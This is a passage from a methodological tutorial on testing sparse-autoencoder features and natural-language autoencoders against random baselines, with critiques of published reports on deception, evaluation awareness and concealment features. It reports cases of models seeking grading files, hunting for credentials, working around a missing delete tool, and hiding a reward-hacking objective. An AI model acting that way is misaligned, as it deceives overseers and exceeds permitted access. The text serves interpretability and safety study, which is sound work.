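A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores the features' directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, they started at random and could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

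Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with SAEs of 73,728 features. In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, measured as a detection score, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. For sparse probing, they pick the feature that differs most between texts with and without a concept, and train a classifier on that feature alone. Chance is 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

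The results for each version are less uniform than this summary suggests. The table gives the share of variation in the activations that each SAE of one design reproduced, and the causal editing scores for SAEs of another design.

| Version | Variation reproduced | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
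| Encoder random and fixed | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Only the second version comes close to the fully trained SAE on both measures, and its directions are far from random. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Training can still change a direction a great deal while keeping its cosine with its starting point at 0.8, because the direction can have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any perpendicular direction that training favors.

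The version with a random encoder matters most for claims about firing, because the encoder determines which inputs activate a feature. Its features were clearly less interpretable. Only about 30% scored above 0.7, while the version with directions close to their random start averaged 0.88. The random-encoder version did relatively better on sparse probing, scoring 0.65, against 0.70 for both the fully trained SAE and the version with random, fixed directions.

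Korznikov and colleagues attribute such probing scores partly to the number of features. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will happen to correlate with a concept. If a random direction points slightly toward the concept, its feature will differ between the two kinds of text on new data as well, unlike the lucky differences in a small sample discussed earlier. A random encoder shows that this correlation doesn't require training the encoder's directions, which testing on new texts would not reveal.

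They also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of them, although the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation. The fourth, the TopK SAE, found 43%, and it found 99.9% when all the features were equally common. An SAE can reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the features that generated them, but how many it misses depends on its design and on the data. The artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

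### When trained and random versions tie

A feature in an untrained network that fires only on the token "Monday" really does respond to Monday, so a language model that describes it that way deserves a high score. The structure comes from the text, a possibility that Heap and colleagues accept. These results therefore need not mean that SAE features are an illusion, and neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues claim that SAEs fail to find learned features.

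A tie between a trained SAE and a random baseline therefore casts doubt on the score more than on any one feature. If a partly random SAE averages 0.87 and a trained one averages 0.90, the higher score doesn't show that the trained SAE learned much. Some of its features could still represent abstract concepts, because a set of good token detectors could have the same average as a mixture of token detectors and abstract features.

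The interpretability test that Korznikov and colleagues use is also fairly easy to pass because, like other detection tests, it rarely catches descriptions that are too broad. Tests with more demanding comparisons may distinguish trained features from random ones, as *SAE-Audit* did by using passages written for other features' names.

A researcher making a claim about one feature should apply the random baseline to the same measurement that supports the claim. If she reports a hit rate of 82% and a background rate of 3% for the deception feature, she needs both rates from the random version too, since an average interpretability score for the whole SAE has little bearing on either number.

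### A general test against random computation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" regions in the salmon's brain because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of locations. The paper argues that interpretability methods often produce similar artifacts on random networks.

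The paper's main example uses a version of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the weak correlations. The more difficult cases are results that are well above chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

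The paper proposes a test for both. The researcher runs her full method on the real system, then repeats it on several randomized systems (the null runs). She calculates a p-value with the same formula as in the shuffle test, counting null runs instead of shuffles. With 20 null runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. When applied to probes, the test removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller.

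For the steering results above, this calculation gives a more cautious answer than the raw counts. If each random direction counts as one null run, there are 50 runs with 48 answers each. To match the three suppressed features' rate of 9.7%, a random direction would need codes in at least 5 of its 48 answers. The random directions produced only six answers with codes in total, so at most one direction could have reached that level. The p-value is therefore either 1/51 or 2/51, about 2% or 4%. The 2,400 answers make each direction's rate more precise, but the number of null runs is still 50.

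What the test shows depends on what the researcher randomizes. The paper suggests randomizing the weights of the whole network or of one block, using partly trained versions of the network, shuffling the labels, or randomly rotating the activations. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations and changes only how they line up with individual neurons. It is therefore a good baseline for a claim about a particular neuron, but useless for a standard linear probe, which does equally well before and after the rotation. A partly trained network is a stricter baseline than an untrained one because it may already have learned simple word patterns.

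A result can have a low p-value and still be only slightly better than the null results. If 20 untrained networks gave likelihood ratios between 20 and 25, the deception feature's ratio of 27 would have the lowest possible p-value, even though training had added little. The researcher should report the null results as well as the p-value.

The number of null runs needed can also become a problem. Correcting a 5% standard for 32,768 features would take more than 655,000 null runs, because p can't get low enough with fewer. Comparing only the best feature from each run avoids this, as in the shuffle test for a whole search. The paper points out that many null runs take little compute, which is true of shuffled labels and rotations. But SAEs for untrained networks have to be trained too. Each SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single GPU, so 20 null runs of that kind would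 take about 240 hours.

Even when a feature beats random networks, several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as the deeper problem. Suppose the deception feature beats rate-matched features, shuffled labels and 20 untrained networks. If most of the deceptive prompts involve secrets, a feature for secrets could have done the same, so the researcher still needs comparison texts such as honest stories about secrets.

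## Writing the report and checking one that omits the baseline

A researcher who has made these comparisons can put the results for one feature in a single table. The table for the deception feature might look like this, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Field | Entry for the deception feature |
|---|---|
| Firing rule | Highest activation in the prompt above 1, ignoring start marker and template tokens; fixed before the target set was run |
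| Target set | 100 new stories that fit a written definition of deception, each with its own scenario; median length 310 tokens |
| Random set | 1,000 prompts from ordinary use, one per user; median length 290 tokens; blind raters found none deceptive |
| Hit rate | 82 of 100, or 82% (73–88%) |
| Background rate | 30 of 1,000, or 3.0% (2.1–4.3%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 27 (19–39) |
| Precision | 2.7% if one prompt in 1,000 is deceptive |
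| Honest versions of the same stories | 61 of 100, or 61% (51–70%) |
| Features searched | 32,768, on separate prompts; only this one tested here |
| Features with a similar background rate | 60 of 800 also fire on at least 82 of the target stories |
| Effect of removing the feature | Not tested |

The raw counts are the most useful entries, because a reader can use them to calculate the intervals, the likelihood ratio and the precision at any prevalence. A paper about hundreds of features could describe the firing rule and the two sets once, then print just the two counts for each feature.

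The rows for honest versions and similar features are the easiest to leave out, since both weaken the case for the name "deception". With them included, the table supports this claim:

> At a threshold of 1, the feature fires on 82% of our deceptive stories and 3% of prompts from ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 is deceptive, about 2.7% of the feature's firings are correct. The feature also fires on 61% of honest versions of the same stories, and 60 of 800 similarly active features fire on as many of the deceptive stories, so we don't claim that it represents deception.

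An overstated version might read:

> We found a deception feature that detects 82% of deceptive prompts with 3% false positives, which shows that the model knows when it is deceiving someone.

Both of its numbers are accurate, but the name "deception feature" doesn't account for the honest stories. Many readers will also take "3% false positives" to mean that 3 alarms in 100 are wrong, when at this prevalence about 97 would be wrong. The last clause is about deception by the model, whereas in the target stories the characters deceive one another and the model only reads about it. A feature that fires on a story about a con artist may stay at zero while the model misleads a user. To support that claim, the researcher would need transcripts in which the model deceives someone, honest transcripts of the same tasks, and an experiment that changes the feature.

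### What to check when a report gives only a hit rate

Many reports include how often a feature fires on its target but not how often it fires on random inputs. A reader can save time by first checking the points that could settle whether the claim holds.

1. How did the researchers choose the target inputs? If they took the feature's strongest examples, the high hit rate follows from the choice, and there is little point in going further.
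2. What counted as a firing? With a threshold of zero, maximum pooling and long prompts, a high hit rate is easy to get.
3. Did the researchers run the same feature, under the same rule, on any other text? The counts may be in an appendix or in a control for another experiment.
4. If not, can public data supply a rough background rate?
5. How many features did the researchers search, and did they count the firings on new texts?
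6. Does the conclusion go beyond the two rates? A claim about monitoring needs a prevalence, and a claim about what the model does with the feature needs an intervention.

For the fourth check, Neuronpedia gives an activation density for many features of public SAEs, which is the share of tokens in a sample of text on which the feature is active. Turning this into a rate per prompt requires knowing how the firings cluster. If every prompt has n tokens and the density is d, then

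d ≤ share of prompts with at least one firing ≤ n × d

The lower limit applies if the feature fires on every token of a few prompts, and the upper limit (or 100%, if that is smaller) applies if no prompt contains more than one firing. Suppose the deception feature has a density of 0.2% and the prompts have 300 tokens. It could then fire on anywhere from 0.2% to 60% of prompts, or on 45% if firings were independent. The researcher measured 41% at a threshold of zero and only 3% at her main threshold of 1.

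The threshold is another reason to treat the density as a rough guide. If a feature's page also plots the distribution of its activations, a reader can estimate what share of them exceeds the threshold. A more serious problem is that the density may have been measured on web pages while the report concerns chat transcripts, where the rate could be higher or lower.

Density is more useful for exposing a bad claim than for confirming a good one. If a feature is active on 30% of tokens, it must fire on at least 30% of prompts of equal length from the same text. At a threshold of zero, its likelihood ratio against that text can't exceed about 3.3, even with a perfect hit rate. A density of 0.2% doesn't confirm a claim, because the feature could still fire on 60% of prompts.

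If the model and SAE are both public, the reader can measure the baseline instead of guessing it, by running 1,000 random prompts through them and applying the report's rule for when the feature counts as firing. For a closed model, only the developer can do this.

### Four published reports

The same fields can serve as a checklist for published work. Anthropic describes two analyses in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). In one, it uses SAE features to flag transcripts from training, and in the other, it looks for signs that the model thinks someone is testing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same signs in Claude Opus 4.6. The fourth report is a forum post by an independent researcher about a Llama model trained to hide an objective.

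Both searches for evaluation awareness use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The first, the activation verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The NLA produces a passage of text for each token, so a "firing" here means that another language model, acting as grader, finds a sign of evaluation awareness in the passage.

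| Field | Feature flags, Mythos Preview | Evaluation awareness, Mythos Preview | Evaluation awareness, Opus 4.6 | Concealment features, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Transcript | Turn | Transcript | Response |
| Firing rule | Highest activation in the calibration set's 99th percentile | Awareness in the response or in the description of one token | Awareness in any of 50 descriptions | None; compares mean activations |
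| Target set | None | Turns from automated audits | 16 evaluations | 3,573 responses that conceal |
| Comparison set | Calibration set, contents not stated | 465 coding transcripts | Coding sessions, ordinary traffic, traffic flagged as harmful | 3,573 responses that confess |
| Rate on target set | Does not apply | 7.6% | Above 5% on 10 of 16 | Not stated |
| Rate on comparison set | 1% by design | About 0.3% | 4% for coding sessions | Not stated |
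| Features searched | Not stated | Does not apply | Does not apply | 65,536 |

### Flags from features during training

Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress by comparing activations on contrasting pairs of texts. It added others that had stood out in individual transcripts. In its June 2026 research updates, Anthropic describes this second method as typical. Researchers find a worrying transcript, identify important features active in it, and use them to monitor other transcripts. The original transcript can't count as evidence for the names of these features, because it is the reason they were chosen.

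The percentile rule gives each feature a background rate of 1% on the calibration set, which is more than many reports offer. How well that rate holds for other transcripts depends on what the set contained. If its transcripts were shorter than the training transcripts, maximum pooling would produce more flags in training just because the transcripts were longer. The 1% rate also applies to each feature separately, so with 50 features that fired independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would set off at least one.

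Anthropic therefore relied heavily on reviewing the flagged transcripts. It used Claude to sort them into clusters, then removed clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. Staff reviewed the most concerning of the remaining clusters by hand. This process directly addresses the difference between reading about deception and practicing it. The card doesn't report the share of flags that survived each step, which would have indicated the method's precision.

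The pipeline doesn't need a hit rate to find transcripts worth reading. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for how its work would be scored, and the model found files with the grading criteria. A reviewer can verify the search and its results from the transcript, regardless of what the feature represents.

The interpretation of another case depends much more on the feature's name. The model was asked to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered this. Anthropic describes the implied restriction as one "which the model internally represents as morally wrong". To assess that reading, it would help to know how often the feature fires when a model works around a missing tool in a way nobody would object to. A background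 rate of 1% on general transcripts isn't enough, because the feature might respond to any apology or failed step.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

The card's second analysis reports both the target rate and the baseline rate. Anthropic first removed audit transcripts in which the scenario or instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the remaining turns, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, mostly without the model expressing it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, a coding tool, seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness, none of it expressed. The rate in the audit turns was therefore about 29 times the rate in internal use. If the turns were independent, the uncertainty in the count of seven alone would put that ratio between 14 and 60.

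Turns from the same transcript are not independent, but the card's figures can also be compared by conversation. Unexpressed awareness appeared in 28.7% of the separate conversations within the audits. The seven coding turns came from at most seven transcripts, or 1.5% of the coding transcripts, so the ratio is at least 19. The audit conversations may have had more turns than the coding transcripts, which could explain part of the gap.

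The comparison set is a weaker point because many audits involve shutdown threats, crimes or other high-stakes situations, which are rare in coding sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness might be more common in more serious real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included a closer control, real traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards. They report low but nonzero rates across their deployment controls.

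Anthropic chose the card's four detailed examples from cases that the verbalizer had flagged and that were also in the top 5% on a separate probe for evaluation awareness. It found the probe noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Even if the two methods were unrelated, about 5% of the verbalizer's flags, or 10 in every 200, would be in the probe's top 5%, so four such examples are weak evidence unless the reader knows how many there were to choose from.

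For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness. They flagged two of 50 Claude Code transcripts and treat that 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. The 95% interval for 2 out of 50 runs from 1% to 13%, so a rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation is hard to distinguish from the rate on coding sessions, and the ten evaluations above 5% shouldn't all count as clear detections. Seven of the ten had no expressed awareness, and the method would add the most on those seven if the higher rates are real.

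Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. They are near misses of the kind discussed earlier, because the topic was evaluation but nobody was evaluating the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the paper, reports that less than 1% of Claude.ai conversations are flagged. If 20% of an evaluation's transcripts were flagged, the ratio would therefore be 5 against coding sessions and more than 20 against ordinary chats.

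Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the grader. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it 97% of the time. This is reassuring about single descriptions, but a transcript is flagged if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so even very small error rates matter. If errors were independent, a 4% rate per transcript would require a false-positive rate of about one in 1,200 per description. Even a perfect score on 186 descriptions could not rule out an error rate of 1.6%, which would cause more than half of all transcripts to be flagged by mistake. The deployment transcripts are therefore much better evidence about false positives than this check.

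The descriptions can also be wrong before any grader reads them, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. Such false claims were common and stayed about as frequent throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur across neighboring tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text, which isn't possible for claims about what the model suspects.

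A background rate from coding sessions accounts for confabulations that occur on any text, but not for those that a dramatic scenario might prompt. The verbalizer could describe a blackmail plot as a safety test because it resembles one, even if Opus 4.6 did not represent it as one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the user prompts in 11 evaluations to make them more realistic without changing the tasks. Measured awareness was equal or lower in all 11, though several differences were within the noise. They also amplified or suppressed directions associated with evaluation awareness in six evaluations, and the measure moved the expected way each time.

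They rightly recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail evaluation, the measured rate was lower than the rate of openly expressed awareness, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant passage.

Another baseline in the paper keeps the text the same and varies the concept. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The verbalizer was therefore not just mentioning foreign languages at random. The researchers later found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers, which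 fit this account.

### Features for concealment

The forum post is about a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it does this. For each of 3,573 prompts, the author compared a response that hides this objective with one that admits it. The author averaged the activations over each response, passed the average to an SAE, and compared each feature's mean activation between the two groups. The author reports that 43 of the 65,536 features still differed significantly after correcting for the number of features tested.

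The post states the size of its search and the correction it used, which many reports omit. However, one of the features it lists as passing has a p-value about six times the cutoff. The post doesn't give a hit rate or a background rate. The largest difference it lists is 0.0398, which could mean that a feature has an activation of 1 on 4% more of the concealing responses, or that its activation is slightly higher on all of them. With thousands of responses in each group, even a very small difference can pass a strict correction.

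Two controls make the result more informative. First, the author repeated the comparison on about 57,000 pairs that differ in whether the model exploits the flaws, not in whether it conceals anything. The concealment features showed no difference on those pairs, so they don't simply separate any two sets of responses used to train this model. Second, the author ran the same responses through the original Llama model.

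| Feature | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The difference for the first feature seems to come from the training. The last feature, which didn't pass the strict correction, separates the responses better in a model that never learned to conceal anything, so it probably responds to their wording.

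Every response in the comparison set is a confession, which assistants rarely write, so the features may be detecting stock phrases rather than concealment. According to the author, feature 6725 often fires on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 on praise for the user's question. Both are common in harmless answers. A feature for stock phrases would separate concealment from confession but also fire on a large share of ordinary responses. The author's run took no more than 40 minutes for 7,146 responses, so adding 1,000 ordinary ones would have taken about six minutes.

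### Whether the model uses the feature

Even a complete table of excellent results shows only when a feature is active, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a "deception" feature and a "secrecy" feature always have the same activation, but later layers respond only to secrecy. Both have a hit rate of 82% and a background rate of 3%, and they would match on any set of ordinary prompts. Changing each feature separately would distinguish them, because only changes to the secrecy feature alter the model's output.

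Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies, but only along the directions in which those prompts differ. If an intervention moves the activations in another direction, the observed data are compatible with any effect unless one makes further assumptions about the network. Their result covers every statistic computed from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts. The hit rate and the background rate contain even less information about effects, because they don't involve the output.

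A researcher with access to the model's weights can do better. The gradient, calculated by one backward pass through the network, measures how steeply the output responds to a small change in each activation. Removing a feature, also known as ablating it, sets its activation to zero. The predicted effect is then

effect ≈ −(activation × slope of the output along the feature's direction), summed over tokens

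If the feature has an activation of 2 on one token and the slope there is 0.1, removing it should lower the output by about 0.2. Guo and colleagues used the log-probability of the correct answer as the output in tasks such as naming a country's capital or completing a simple sum.

They compared this prediction with one based only on association. For the second prediction, they fitted a straight line between the feature's score on the last token and the output, then used it to predict how much the output should change when the feature is removed. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall.

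| Model | Gradient | Association |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 97% | 35% |

The figures in the last column are below the 50% expected from a coin toss, but reversing the predictions wouldn't necessarily work well, because Guo and colleagues scored only removals that had some effect and counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The fitted line uses only the last token, so it predicts no effect for a feature that fires only earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, association predicted an effect near zero for about a third of the selected features, while the gradient predicted a larger one. The result for Llama also comes from few features.

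Guo and colleagues' example of a wrong choice comes from the larger Gemma model, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the strongest statistical link to the task barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, although removing it changed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

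The gradient is reliable only for small changes. At a feature's maximum observed activation, it still predicted the direction of steering's effect in nearly every case. At five times that strength, the prediction was off by more than half its size for most features. The gradient can help a researcher decide which features to test, but she still has to remove or amplify the feature at the strength that matters for her claim.

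Suppressing or amplifying a feature can reduce the same behavior. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model lacked the credentials to finish a coding task and searched the computer's memory for them while a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Anthropic found that suppressing this feature reduced the search because the model kept to ordinary methods. Amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model then called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative view of it. A report that the feature "drives" or "prevents" credential theft would be wrong, since neither description fits both results.

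Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show how to test an observation from activations with an experiment. They told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then had a user ask for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned it. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. This is evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using. However, the behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

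For the deception feature, the last row of the reporting table should therefore stay at "not tested" until the researcher removes the feature on new prompts and measures how often the model deceives. She also needs to repeat the measurement with similarly active features removed instead. If removing the deception feature lowers the rate of deceptive answers from 40% to 38%, and removing each of 20 similar features lowers it by zero to three points, she has found no distinctive effect. The model may still use the feature, since other features may carry the same information and make up for its loss. To check, she could remove the related features together and compare the result with removing equally large groups of similarly active features.
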